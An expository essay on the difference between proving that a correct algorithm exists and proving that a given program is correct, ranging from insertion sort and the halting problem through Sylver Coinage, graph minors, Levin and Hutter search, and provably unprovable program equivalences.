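# Proving that a good algorithm exists and proving that a given program is one

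## What it means for an algorithm to exist, to have a property, and to be proved to have it

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing something, and a program is a text in a programming language that makes a computer carry out the procedure. Mathematicians and computer scientists prove two kinds of theorem about them. Some theorems establish that an algorithm with a desirable property exists, meaning that at least one possible program has the property, while others establish that a particular program, which someone has written and intends to run, has it. People call either result "a provably correct algorithm", but only a theorem about the particular program gives a reason to trust it.

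A property is anything true or false of a program's behaviour, such as "halts on every input" or "never outputs an unsafe command". Sorting a list of numbers makes a convenient example, because everybody knows what the answer should look like. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-checked proofs, gives a program that comes, in slightly simplified notation, to this:

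```
insert i []       = [i]
insert i (h :: t) = if i ≤ h then i :: h :: t
                    else h :: insert i t

sort []           = []
sort (h :: t)     = insert h (sort t)
```

Here `[]` is the empty list and `h :: t` is a list with first entry h and remainder t. To sort a list, the program sets the first entry aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts the first entry where it belongs.

Proving that a sorting program works requires a specification, which is a property stated precisely enough to be proved. The specification in Software Foundations requires that, for every input list, the output is in ascending order and is a permutation of the input (the same entries, the same number of times each). Both requirements are necessary, because a program that always returns the empty list meets the first, and a program that returns its input unchanged meets the second.

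The proof is by induction on the length of the list. Suppose `insert` puts a new number i into an ordered list. If the list is empty, the result has one entry and is in order. If not, let h be the list's first entry. If i ≤ h, i goes in front of the list, and the result is in order. Otherwise h stays in front, and everything after it is in order (by the induction hypothesis) and no smaller than h. So `insert` preserves order, and since `sort` starts from the empty list and only inserts, its output is in order. A similar induction shows that no entry is lost or duplicated.

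Software Foundations sets this proof up in Coq, since renamed Rocq, a proof assistant in which a person writes definitions, theorems and proofs and the software checks every step. In computer science, formal verification means proving, with machine-checked steps, that a given system meets a specification. Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, another version of the same chapter, warns that nobody can prove they have the right specification. The best they can do is write it in two ways (neighbouring entries are in order; any earlier entry is no bigger than any later one) and prove that the two agree.

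### Four claims about sorting

With the specification fixed, there are four different things one might assert:

- Some program sorts correctly.
- Somebody can produce a program that sorts correctly.
- This program, the one printed above, sorts correctly.
- A fixed theory proves that this program sorts correctly.

A theory here is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, such as Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers), ZFC set theory or the logic built into Coq. A theory is sound if it proves only true statements. If a sound theory proves that this program sorts, then the program does sort. If it sorts, then a sorting program exists, and anyone can produce one by copying it, even without knowing that it is correct.

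These implications do not hold in reverse. For some problems, mathematicians have proved that an algorithm exists, but nobody can write it down. For any of the standard theories, some programs behave well but cannot be proved to do so in that theory. The existence of correct sorting programs also does not guarantee that the one on your computer is correct. *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct* cites a bug that de Gouw and colleagues found in TimSort, one of the sorting programs in Java's standard library, long after correct sorting algorithms were known. The paper then proves the actual code of the library's other sorting program correct, using KeY, a verification tool for Java. It also reports that, although the program was correct, a comment in its source code describing a condition supposed to hold on every pass through a loop was false.

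The gap can be much wider, even for a program that is easy to write. Suppose we add a step to insertion sort. Given a list of n numbers, with n at least 2, the new program first checks whether 2n is the sum of two primes. If it is, the program returns the sorted list, and if not, it returns the sorted list backwards. The program halts on every input, but it sorts correctly if and only if every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unproved since 1742. Plain insertion sort is known to sort every list, but nobody can show that the new program does without proving the conjecture.

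A constructive proof shows that an object exists by supplying it or a method for producing it. *Verified Insertion Sort in Rocq* (Frade, 2025) has students prove that every list has an ordered permutation. For the empty list, they supply the empty list. For a longer list, the induction hypothesis gives them an ordered version of everything after the first entry, and they insert the first entry into it. Read as instructions, this proof is insertion sort. It yields a sorting program and a certificate that the output meets the specification. Such a proof establishes that a correct program exists, produces one and verifies it, but it doesn't help verify a program written separately, such as TimSort.

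### The text and the function

The function a program computes is its pairing of inputs with outputs, regardless of the steps in between. Different program texts can compute the same function. For example, changing `≤` to `<` in `insert` doesn't change the function that `sort` computes, though the changed line alone doesn't show why. The change does affect the function that `insert` computes. Inserting 3 into the unsorted list 3, 1 gives 3, 3, 1 with `≤` and 3, 1, 3 with `<`. But `sort` only applies `insert` to sorted lists, and both versions give the same results on those.

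Each list of numbers has exactly one ordered arrangement, so the specification allows only one function, and every correct sorting program computes it. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, illustrates this with two mergesort programs (split the list, sort the halves, merge them) and two quicksort programs (separate small entries from large ones, sort each group). All four programs compute the same function, but people would ordinarily say they implement two algorithms. Yanofsky proposes that an algorithm is the set of all programs that are "essentially" the same, for example because they differ only in the order of two unrelated steps. He concedes that what counts as essentially the same is a subjective decision, and *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) presents this as one of several objections to defining algorithms this way. The disagreement doesn't affect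 existence theorems, because an algorithm for a task exists exactly when some program for the task exists.

Whether a program meets the sorting specification depends only on the function it computes, but how hard this is to prove depends on the program's text. The program in Filliâtre's *Insertion sort (arrays)* sorts an array in place by shifting entries to make room, and Filliâtre remarks that verifying this is harder than verifying several faster sorting algorithms. Halfway through a shift, one entry is in two places and another is in none, so the obvious claim, that the array is a permutation of the original, is false, and the proof needs a more roundabout one.

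A proof about a text also assumes some account of what the text means when it runs. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating. Jon Bentley proved a version of it correct in his book *Programming Pearls* and also tested it. Two decades later Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported a bug in it, which his own version in Java's standard library had also contained for about nine years. Both programs computed the midpoint as (low + high) / 2, which is correct in ordinary arithmetic. But a Java int cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, so in a list of about a billion entries or more the sum can overflow, come out negative and crash the program. Many mergesort programs, which also split lists in the middle, have the same bug. Bentley's proof was about a program that works with unlimited whole numbers, and the corresponding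 statement about 32-bit numbers was false.

Bloch concludes that programmers must test programs as well as prove things about them. That is reasonable, but testing would probably not have caught this bug either, since, as Bloch says, lists long enough to trigger it were inconceivable when Bentley wrote. A proof that modelled the machine's actual arithmetic would have caught it. Bloch's first suggested fix for C relied on behaviour that the C standard does not guarantee, and he corrected it in 2008.

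### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

All of these proofs took human effort, one program at a time. No single algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it sorts. The reason starts with the halting problem, the simpler question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input.

Strachey (1965), in *An impossible program*, a letter to *The Computer Journal*, recalled that Alan Turing had once given him a proof in a railway carriage that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops. In outline, suppose that `halts(p)` always returns an answer, true if program p stops and false if it runs forever. Let g be a program that computes `halts(g)`, then loops forever if the answer is true and stops if it is false. (By a standard construction, a program can obtain its own text.) Whichever answer `halts(g)` returns is wrong, so no such `halts`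 exists. Computer scientists therefore call the question undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, formalised the result for LISP programs and had a machine check the proof, after suggesting the definitions and intermediate lemmas to it.

Sorting inherits the difficulty. Suppose somebody had an algorithm D that decides, for every program, whether it sorts correctly. Given any program a and input i, write a new program t that works as follows on a list:

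1. Run a on i, and ignore the result.
2. Return the list, sorted by insertion sort.

If a halts on i, then t reaches its second step and sorts correctly. If a runs forever on i, then t never returns, so it does not sort. Applying D to the text of t would therefore reveal whether a halts on i, without running t. D would solve the halting problem, so D does not exist.

The same argument works for any property that depends only on the function a program computes, provided some programs have it and others lack it. If a program that never halts on any input lacks the property, any program b that has it can replace insertion sort in the second step, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. If the program that never halts has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead. This proves Rice's theorem, which states that every such property is undecidable. The theorem doesn't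 cover properties of a program's text, some of which are decidable, such as whether it contains the word "if".

Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that is right about every program, but it leaves open whether each program has some argument that is right about it. The induction above is such an argument for insertion sort. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, denied that there is any "effective general method" but added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Commenters on *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, a forum post about AI agents that inspect each other's source code, correct the post on this point with the example of a program that consists of "return 0" and provably halts.

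For one fixed program, the yes-or-no question is always decidable, for a trivial reason. The earlier program sorts only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. One algorithm ignores its input and prints "yes", and another ignores its input and prints "no". One of these two correctly answers whether the program sorts, so an algorithm that decides the question exists. Anybody can write down both algorithms, each one line long. We don't know which one is correct, but decidability requires only that a correct one exists.

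### Verifiers, and neural networks as programs

A verifier is a program that examines other programs and certifies some of them. It is sound if every program it certifies meets the specification, and complete if, given enough time, it certifies every program in its class that meets the specification. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a verifier that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete.

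For sorting, with all programs as the class, no verifier is both sound and complete. Take a program a and an input i, and write a program u that, on a list of length n, runs a on i for n steps. It then returns the list sorted, or sorted backwards if a has halted by then. So u sorts correctly exactly when a never halts on i. A sound and complete verifier would eventually certify u if a never halts, and running a on i would eventually show that it halts if it does. Running the verifier and a side by side would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Some people who build verifiers therefore accept that a sound tool will fail to certify some good programs. Others ask the programmer to supply a proof along with the program, or restrict the language. Coq, for example, accepts only functions that return a result on every input.

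These questions are decidable for real computers, since a machine with finite memory must either stop or return to an earlier state. That decidability is of little practical use, because a machine with a million two-state components has 2^1,000,000 possible states.

Neural networks are a restricted class of programs too. A network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, called weights, and adds up the results, usually with a further constant. Most layers then apply a simple function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A very small network can sort two non-negative numbers x and y. Its first layer computes ReLU(x), ReLU(y) and c = ReLU(y − x), and its second outputs y − c and x + c. If y is larger, c is the difference and the outputs are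 x, y; otherwise c is zero and they are y, x. This is a complete proof of correctness, and it is short because a person chose the weights specifically for sorting. In practice, a training procedure sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the outputs on a collection of examples. The resulting network may have billions of weights. It is still a definite program text, and each pass through its layers halts, but nobody wrote it around a lemma like "`insert` preserves order", so anyone who wants to prove something about it has to find the lemmas afterwards.

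## Algorithms proved to exist that nobody can write down

One of two one-line programs correctly answers whether the Goldbach version of insertion sort works, but nobody knows which. This example can look like a trick because the program only has to print one answer. Mathematicians have also proved that some algorithm answers a question about the game of Sylver Coinage in each of infinitely many cases, but they can't write that algorithm down.

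### Sylver Coinage

John Conway invented the game Sylver Coinage, and Berlekamp, Conway and Guy analysed it in their book *Winning Ways for Your Mathematical Plays* (1982). Two players take turns naming positive whole numbers. Nobody may name a number that is a sum of numbers already named, with repeats allowed, and whoever names 1 loses. For example, once the players have named 4 and 5, nobody may name 13, because 13 = 4 + 4 + 5, and the only numbers left are 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 11.

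Every game ends. Let d be the greatest common divisor of the numbers named so far. Only finitely many multiples of d remain available, so eventually a player must name a number that lowers d. This can happen only finitely often, and once d is 1, only finitely many numbers remain. So one of the players can force a win from any position. Conway (2002), in *More Infinite Games*, argues by contradiction: if neither player could force a win from some position, some move would lead to another such position, and so on without end.

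Opening with 4 loses to a short strategy. The second player names 6, which leaves 1, 2, 3 and the odd numbers from 5 upwards, and then answers 2 with 3, 3 with 2, and any larger odd number with its partner in the pairs 5 and 7, 9 and 11, 13 and 15, and so on. Eventually the first player has only 1 left.

R. L. Hutchings proved that opening with 5 wins, but the proof doesn't produce a strategy. Suppose the second player replies with 4, leaving 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 11. Naming any of the smaller numbers rules out 11 (naming 7 does, for example, because 11 = 7 + 4). If naming 11 wins, the first player names it. If it doesn't, the second player has a winning reply r, and the first player can name r immediately instead. Since r rules out 11 anyway, this produces the same position with the roles reversed. The first player wins in both cases, but the argument doesn't show which move wins. Hutchings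 showed that it works whenever the first two numbers named have no common factor, except for 2 and 3. Every legal reply to a prime has no common factor with it, so every prime above 3 is a winning opening.

Boyers, Burton and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Winning Strategies in Sylver Coinage When 4 Has Been Chosen* that this nonconstructive proof gives no insight into how to play. Anybody can still write a program that finds the moves by trying every continuation, because only finitely many numbers remain after the second player's reply. The search is slow. In *Theory and Practice of Sylver Coinage*, Sicherman (2002) counts 158,793 positions reachable once the players have named 12 and 17.

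The missing algorithm is for a different question, whether a given number n is a winning opening. If n has a prime factor p above 3 and is not p itself, n loses because the second player can name p. That move rules out everything that n did, so the position is the same as if the game had opened with p. The remaining numbers are 1, which loses at once, and the others of the form 2ᵃ3ᵇ.

Suppose that one of these, m = 2ᵃ3ᵇ, wins. Then every larger multiple of m loses, because the second player can reply with m. So no winning opening divides another. Any other winning opening of this form must therefore have an exponent of 2 below a or an exponent of 3 below b. Each particular exponent of 2 can occur only once, since of two numbers with the same exponent of 2, one divides the other, and the same goes for exponents of 3. So there are at most a + b others. The winning openings of this form make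 up a finite list L, which may be empty, and the following program is correct:

```
wins(n) = true     if n is a prime greater than 3
          true     if n is in L
          false    otherwise
```

Nobody knows what L is. The eight smallest candidates (1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 12) all lose. The next is 16, and Conway offered $1,000 in *Five $1,000 Problems* to anyone who could determine whether it wins. *Sylver Coinage*, Sicherman's web page with additions from 2026, lists a new analysis of positions that include 6 and 16, but no solution for 16 itself. If 16 wins, L has at most five members, and any others would still be unknown. Conway writes that an algorithm exists for deciding who wins from an arbitrary position, "but I do not know what the algorithm is".

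A computer search could settle the opening move 16 only if that move loses. Hutchings's theorem shows that every odd reply to 16 loses, but there are infinitely many even replies. Sicherman notes that a finite computation determines who wins when the numbers named so far have greatest common divisor 2, though it may be very long. For example, after the players have named 8, 30 and 34, the only winning move is 49,337. A program could work through the even replies that leave a greatest common divisor of 2 and might find one that wins. If 16 is a winning opening, the program would run forever, because nobody has proved how far it needs to look.

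Chomp, a related game, has a known algorithm on some infinite boards. Players take turns removing an element of an ordered set together with everything above it, and whoever takes the lowest element loses. *Chomp on numerical semigroups* (2017) considers boards that contain all but finitely many whole numbers, and proves that if the first player can win, some winning first move lies below a limit that can be calculated from the board. The limit is enormous, but every first move leaves a finite game, so a program that tries each move up to the limit will eventually determine whether the first player can win.

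### The graph minor theorem

Finite but unknown lists also occur in graph theory, where they are used to prove that a large class of algorithms exists. A graph is a set of points with lines, called edges, joining some of them. A graph H is a minor of a graph G if you can turn G into H by deleting points, deleting edges and contracting edges. Contracting an edge means shrinking it until the points at its two ends merge.

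A property of graphs is minor-closed if every minor of a graph with the property also has it. One example is planarity, which means that you can draw the graph on paper without edges crossing. Deleting part of such a drawing or shrinking an edge creates no crossings.

If a graph lacks some minor-closed property, we can keep deleting and contracting for as long as the result still lacks it. Each step makes the graph smaller, so the process eventually stops at a graph that lacks the property although all of its smaller minors have it. Such graphs are the property's forbidden minors. A graph has the property exactly when it contains none of them as minors.

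Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved, in twenty papers published between 1983 and 2004, that any collection of finite graphs in which none is a minor of another must be finite (counting graphs with the same structure as one). No forbidden minor is a minor of another, so every minor-closed property has a finite list of forbidden minors. They also proved that for each fixed graph H, some program tests in polynomial time whether H is a minor of an input graph. Polynomial time means that the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the size of the input. Running the program for each forbidden minor tests for the property, and because the number of runs is fixed, the whole test takes polynomial time.

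Klaus Wagner proved that the list for planarity contains two graphs, K₅ and K₃,₃. K₅ has five points, each joined to all the others. K₃,₃ has two groups of three points, with each point joined only to the three points in the other group. Counting edges shows that neither graph is planar. A planar graph with n ≥ 3 points has at most 3n − 6 edges, which is 9 for five points, but K₅ has 10. If the graph has no triangles, the limit is 2n − 4, which is 8 for six points, but K₃,₃ has no triangles and 9 edges.

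The test can be applied to the Petersen graph, which consists of a pentagon, a five-pointed star inside it, and five spokes, each joining a corner of the pentagon to the nearest tip of the star. Contracting the spokes leaves five points. The pentagon's edges connect neighbouring points and the star's edges connect all the other pairs. The result is K₅, so the Petersen graph is not planar.

For other properties, the theorem proves that a fast test exists before anybody can run one. For example, some graphs can be placed in three-dimensional space so that no two of their loops are linked like those in a chain. This property is minor-closed, so a polynomial-time test for it exists, even though each graph has infinitely many placements and it isn't obvious that any algorithm can decide the question. Mathematicians later found the complete list of forbidden minors for this property, which consists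 of seven graphs, including the Petersen graph. For the property that a graph can be placed so that no loop forms a knot, they have found more than two hundred forbidden minors but have not proved that any list is complete.

A program that uses a list of forbidden minors is still partly reliable when nobody has proved the list complete. If it finds a forbidden minor, the graph certainly lacks the property, but if it finds none, the graph may still lack the property because it contains a minor missing from the list.

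No general method can compute a property's list of forbidden minors from a program that tests the property, even when the test is easy. Take any program a, and call a graph with n points "good" if a has not halted within n steps. Running a for n steps tests whether the graph is good. Goodness is minor-closed because a minor never has more points than the original graph. If a never halts, every graph is good and the list is empty. If a halts after exactly t steps (t at least 1), the list consists of one graph, with t points and no edges. A method that computed the list from the testing program would therefore solve the halting problem.

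### Levin's universal search

With an unknown list of forbidden minors, we know that a fast program exists but can't write it down. Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, is a program that anybody can write down, but for many problems nobody knows whether it is fast. It applies when a proposed solution is easy to check. Finding the factors of a large number may be hard, for instance, but checking them only takes a multiplication. The search works as follows:

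1. List all programs, written as strings of bits.
2. Run them all in parallel on the problem, giving a program of length l bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time. (The fractions add up to at most 1 if no program's text is the beginning of another's.)
3. Whenever a program outputs something, check whether it solves the problem.
4. Stop at the first output that passes.

A single processor can do this by alternating between programs. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a schedule that runs the programs in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second remaining step, and program k gets one step in 2ᵏ.

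Most of the programs crash, run forever or print nonsense, but they can't cause a wrong answer, because the check rejects incorrect output. Nobody has to know which programs are good. If the problem has no solution, though, the search never stops.

Suppose a program l bits long solves the problem in time T, including the check. The search gives it a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, so the search finishes within 2ˡ × T. For a program of 100 bits, which is less than 13 characters of ordinary text, 2ˡ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If that program takes one second, the search is guaranteed to finish only within about 4 × 10²² years, roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. The insertion sort program given earlier is about 1,000 bits long as plain text, which makes the slowdown factor about 10³⁰¹.

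This factor does not depend on the input, so the time universal search takes to sort a list grows no faster with the list's length than that of any sorting program, including those not yet invented (counting the time to check the output). The factor nevertheless makes universal search useless for sorting. Hutter notes that researchers have used versions of Levin search on some difficult machine-learning problems. The method is most promising where a very short program solves the problem.

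For many problems, we don't know how fast universal search is, even if we ignore the constant. One example is finding values for true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. Proposed values are easy to check. If any program can find such values in polynomial time whenever they exist, universal search can too. Whether such a program exists is the P versus NP problem, which is unsolved. So we can write down universal search and know that every answer it gives is right, but proving that it is fast on this problem would also settle P versus NP.

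### Hutter's algorithm

Levin's method fails when checking an answer takes about as long as finding it. Hutter gives the example of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers. The standard method takes n²(2n − 1) arithmetic operations, and Volker Strassen's takes at most a constant times n^2.81. Hutter knew of no check substantially faster than Strassen's method. Without a fast check on each answer, you need another reason to trust the program that produced it, and Hutter's algorithm, M, requires a proof.

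M starts with a program p\* that computes the right answers, perhaps very slowly. It then runs three processes side by side:

- With 10% of the computing time, it goes through all possible proofs in a fixed theory. Whenever a proof establishes that some program p gives the same output as p\* on every input, and that p never takes more than t(x) steps on an input x, M adds p and t to a list.
- With another 10%, it calculates the time limits t(x) for its actual input x, and picks the program with the lowest limit found so far.
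- With the remaining 80%, it runs the program currently picked for 1 step, then 2, then 4, and so on, switching whenever a program with a lower limit turns up. It prints the first answer that one of these runs produces.

Hutter proves that for every program p and time limit t with such a proof, M takes at most 5·t(x) + d·s(x) + c steps, where s(x) is the time needed to calculate t(x), and d and c depend on p, t and the proof but not on x. Levin's search multiplies the whole running time by an enormous factor, which is only 5 here. The extra time is now in the constants, chiefly c, which covers the time spent looking for the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's estimate of c exceeds 10³⁰² steps. M can keep its list of proved programs so that it only has to search once, but even one search of that length is infeasible.

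The existence of a fast program is no longer enough to make the search fast. Hutter writes of multiplication that if a method taking about n² log n steps exists, M is guaranteed to match it up to a constant. But his theorem also requires that the method's correctness and time limit be provable in the theory. M does not use a fast, correct program that lacks these proofs, and some programs lack them. Hutter considers the restriction mild in practice, since people who invent algorithms for well-specified problems usually prove them correct. He accepts that M does not help with poorly specified problems.

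Because M only has to match programs with proofs, it also avoids an obstacle that Manuel Blum discovered. Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another is much faster on all but finitely many inputs, so no algorithm could match them all.

The theory in which M searches for proofs cannot prove M itself correct, as Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter. If the theory were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that some wrong program always agrees with p\*, and M could then run that program and print its output. So a proof within the theory that M is correct would yield a proof that the theory is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic. Hutter's proof that M gives the right answers is therefore outside that theory and assumes that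 what the theory proves about programs is true.

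## Programs whose good behaviour is true but unprovable

There are explicit examples of the programs that Hutter's algorithm M misses, which behave well although the theory it searches cannot prove it. Hartmanis and Hopcroft (1976), in *Independence results in computer science*, argued that many open problems in computer science may have no solution within formal systems such as set theory. One of their results concerns a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that follows a finite table of instructions to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. As Sachse-Åkerlind (1983) states the theorem in *Provable Conditions in Computational Complexity Theory*, the machine takes n² steps on inputs of length n, but the chosen theory cannot prove that it takes fewer than 2ⁿ.

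The two bounds differ greatly. For n = 50, n² is 2,500 and 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁵. At a billion steps per second, the machine finishes in 2.5 microseconds, but the theory cannot rule out that it takes 13 days.

### A machine that searches for a proof that it is fast

Choose a sound theory T, such as ZFC if we assume that ZFC is sound. Call the machine H, and let S be the statement "for every n from 5 upwards, H takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps on every input of length n". (For n = 2, 3 and 4, n² is at least as large as 2ⁿ.) A program can obtain its own text, as in the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, so H can contain a statement about itself. On an input of length n, H works as follows:

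1. Go through the possible proofs in T, in a fixed order, for at most n steps, looking for a proof of S.
2. If the search finds one, count to 2ⁿ and then accept the input, meaning stop with the answer "yes".
3. If the search doesn't find one, wait until n² steps have passed and then accept.

Suppose T proves S. The proof comes somewhere in the fixed order, so the search finds it whenever the input is long enough. On all of those inputs H takes at least 2ⁿ steps, which makes S false. But T is sound, so it can't prove a false statement. Therefore T doesn't prove S, the search always fails, and H takes n² steps on every input, so S is true.

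The argument uses the soundness of T to rule out a proof of a false S. If T proved false statements, it might prove S, and H would then be slow. A weaker assumption, that T is consistent, is enough. If H were slow on some input, T could prove this by listing the steps of that run, and T would then prove both S and its negation.

We have just proved S, although T can't. Our proof assumed that T is consistent, which T can't prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If we add the consistency of T to its axioms, the enlarged theory does prove S. But if we then have H search the enlarged theory instead of T, we get another machine that is fast, and the enlarged theory can't prove that it is.

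For any particular n, such as 1,000, T can prove that H takes n² steps on every input of length n, because there are finitely many such inputs and each run is finite. But T has no single proof that covers every n.

### Adding a step counter

Someone who needs H to be fast can add a step limit to it instead of trying to prove S. Let C be a machine that runs H while counting its steps on a spare tape. If H accepts within n² steps, C accepts. Otherwise C rejects, stopping H if it is still running after n² steps. The step counter is a wrapper, which is code around a program that enforces a property whatever the program does. T can prove that C takes at most a fixed multiple of n² steps, and the proof depends only on the counter.

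H always finishes in time, so C accepts every input, as H does. T can prove that H accepts every input, because steps 2 and 3 both end in accepting. If T could also prove that C and H accept the same inputs, it could prove that C accepts every input. That would mean that H always finishes within n² steps, and S would follow. Since T doesn't prove S, it doesn't prove that C and H accept the same inputs.

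So T proves that H gives the right answer and that C is fast, but it does not prove that H is fast or that C gives the right answer. The counter guarantees C's speed by allowing a wrong answer in a case that never occurs, but T can't prove that this case never occurs. The task itself is easy, since a machine that accepts immediately without reading its input is provably fast and right.

### Which tasks have a provably fast program

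Complexity theorists usually classify tasks rather than machines. A set of inputs belongs to the class for time limit t if some machine accepts exactly that set and takes at most t(n) steps on inputs of length n. Juris Hartmanis compared each of these classes with a provable version, which contains a set only if some machine accepts exactly that set and T proves that this machine keeps to the limit. The set of all inputs is in the provable class even if T can't prove that H is fast, because T can prove that a machine that accepts every input immediately keeps to the limit.

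Sachse-Åkerlind reports two of Hartmanis's theorems. For some computable time limits, the provable class is strictly smaller than the true one. Some set is accepted by a machine that keeps to the limit, but there is no specific machine accepting the set for which T can prove this. For memory, the two classes are the same whenever the limit is the amount of tape used by some machine B that always halts and uses at least n squares on inputs of length n.

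Memory is easier because a machine can reuse tape. Suppose a machine A in fact never uses more tape than B. We can build a new machine that first runs B on every input of length n, one after another over the same squares, and marks the furthest square B reaches. It then runs A and rejects if A would pass the mark. This machine provably keeps to the limit. Since A never passes the mark, the new machine accepts the same inputs as A, so the set A accepts is in the provable class. T may be unable to prove that the two machines agree, but membership in the class doesn't require such a proof.

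The same method fails for time, because running B to find the limit would use up the time allowed. A step counter works for n² because a machine can count to n² in about n² steps. For some other limits, no machine can compute the number of steps allowed before it has used them all.

This difficulty also arises for programs that call other programs. An oracle machine can query an outside function, called the oracle, and receives each answer in one step. It's reasonable to allow more time for long answers, so Kawamura and Steinberg (2017), in *Polynomial running times for polynomial-time oracle machines*, consider time limits that depend on n and on the size of the oracle, meaning the length of its longest answer to any query of length at most n. If queries consist of zeros and ones, there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 of them. The machine generally can't find the longest answer without trying them all, which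 may take far longer than the limit allows. A counter still works for a fixed limit such as n², but there is no general way to attach one for these variable limits.

One remedy is to allow only oracles whose answers never get shorter as the questions get longer. A single question of length n then reveals the length of the longest answer to any question of length n or less. Kawamura and Steinberg cite objections that this restriction is unnatural in practice. They propose a stricter definition of a fast oracle machine, under which every fast machine can carry a counter, but they prove that this definition excludes some tasks that are feasible under the usual one.

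### An unprovable counterpart for every program

H performs a task that nobody needs a program for. Case and Ralston (2016), in *Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs & Many Resultant Subtleties*, proved that every program, including useful ones, has an equivalent program that T cannot prove equivalent to it. Their construction, applied to insertion sort, gives something like this, where n is the length of the list:

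```
sort2 list = if n steps of searching T's proofs find a proof
                that sort2 and sort agree on every list
             then sort list, backwards
             else sort list
```

If T proved that `sort` and `sort2` agree on every list, `sort2` would find the proof whenever its input was long enough, and would return the sorted list backwards. The two programs would then disagree on any such list whose entries were not all equal, and T would have proved a falsehood. So there is no such proof, and `sort2` sorts every list correctly. But T can't prove that `sort2` is correct. T can prove that `sort` is correct, and only one function meets the sorting specification, so a proof in T that `sort2` is correct would give a proof that the two programs agree.

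Case and Ralston contrast such programs with the entries to a contest for C code that is deliberately hard to read. `sort2` is easy to read, since it's ordinary insertion sort behind a test that always fails. But we must already trust T to see that the test always fails.

The general theorem has to cover programs that run forever on some inputs. Let p be any program that takes a number x and, if it halts, returns a number. Case and Ralston construct two programs from it:

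- e₁ returns p(x) + 1 if a search of x steps finds a proof in T that e₁ and p compute the same function. Otherwise it runs p on x.
- e₂ returns 0 if a search of x steps finds a proof in T that e₂ and p compute the same function. Otherwise it runs p on x.

Suppose p halts on infinitely many inputs, and so on arbitrarily large ones. If T proved that e₁ and p compute the same function, e₁ would return p(x) + 1 for all large enough x on which p halts. The two programs would then disagree on those inputs, contrary to what T proved. So T has no such proof, and e₁ is the program we want.

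This argument fails if p halts on only finitely many inputs, because adding 1 makes no difference when p returns nothing. But if T proved that e₂ and p compute the same function, e₂ would return 0 on every large input and so would differ from p, which halts on only finitely many. In this case, therefore, e₂ is the program we want.

Whichever of the two candidates works, its length is at most a fixed multiple of p's length, and its running time is at most a fixed multiple of p's running time plus the lengths of p and the input. Case and Ralston describe these multiples as small. An algorithm can quickly produce both candidates from the text of p, but Case and Ralston prove that no algorithm can always produce a single program that works. We always know that one of the two candidates works, and for a program like insertion sort, which halts on every input, we know it is e₁.

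What T can prove also depends on the programming language. Case and Ralston construct an artificial language in which T never proves that two different programs compute the same function, even though we can translate every ordinary program into this language and translate its programs back. In another of their languages, infinitely many programs can run any program we give them, but T can prove this about exactly one of them.

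### Small machines that ZFC cannot settle

A program's good behaviour can also be unprovable when the program doesn't refer to itself. Tachikawa (2022), in *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory*, describes a program that goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, checks whether each one encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of ZFC, and halts if it finds one. The program therefore runs forever exactly when ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't prove that the program runs forever. If ZFC is also sound, it can't prove that the program halts either, because the program doesn't halt.

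In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson wrote out a variant of this program as a Turing machine with 7,910 states. Each state corresponds to a row in the machine's instruction table, so the number of states measures the program's length. Machines with fewer than 1,000 states are now known.

These numbers limit what ZFC can prove about all machines of the same size. Suppose ZFC could prove that every 7,910-state machine that halts when started on a blank tape does so within some particular number of steps. We could then run Yedidia and Aaronson's machine for that many steps. It would still be running, so ZFC could prove that it never halts, which is impossible if ZFC is sound.

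We can also turn the search for a contradiction into a program that halts quickly on every input. Given a list of length n, the program runs the search for n steps, then returns the list sorted, or sorted backwards if the search has found a contradiction. This program sorts every list if ZFC is consistent, but in that case ZFC can't prove that it does.

### Whether ordinary programs are like this

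Ordinary programs don't search for contradictions in set theory. The examples so far all depend on self-reference, either in the program itself, as in H and `sort2`, or in the proof of Gödel's theorem. Similar problems appear in other subjects because people have encoded programs in them. *Independence results in computer science* includes a grammar, a finite set of rules for generating strings of symbols, for which there is no proof in set theory either that the rules generate every possible string or that they don't. Tachikawa constructs a theory in physics that has a certain symmetry-breaking property if and only if ZFC is consistent.

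DeMillo and Lipton, in *Some Connections Between Mathematical Logic and Complexity Theory* (1979), distinguish self-referential unprovable statements from those that are interesting in their own right. If we add an axiom to settle a self-referential statement, we can construct another unprovable statement of the same kind for the enlarged theory. The interesting statements make no explicit reference to proofs or halting programs, and adding suitable axioms settles them permanently.

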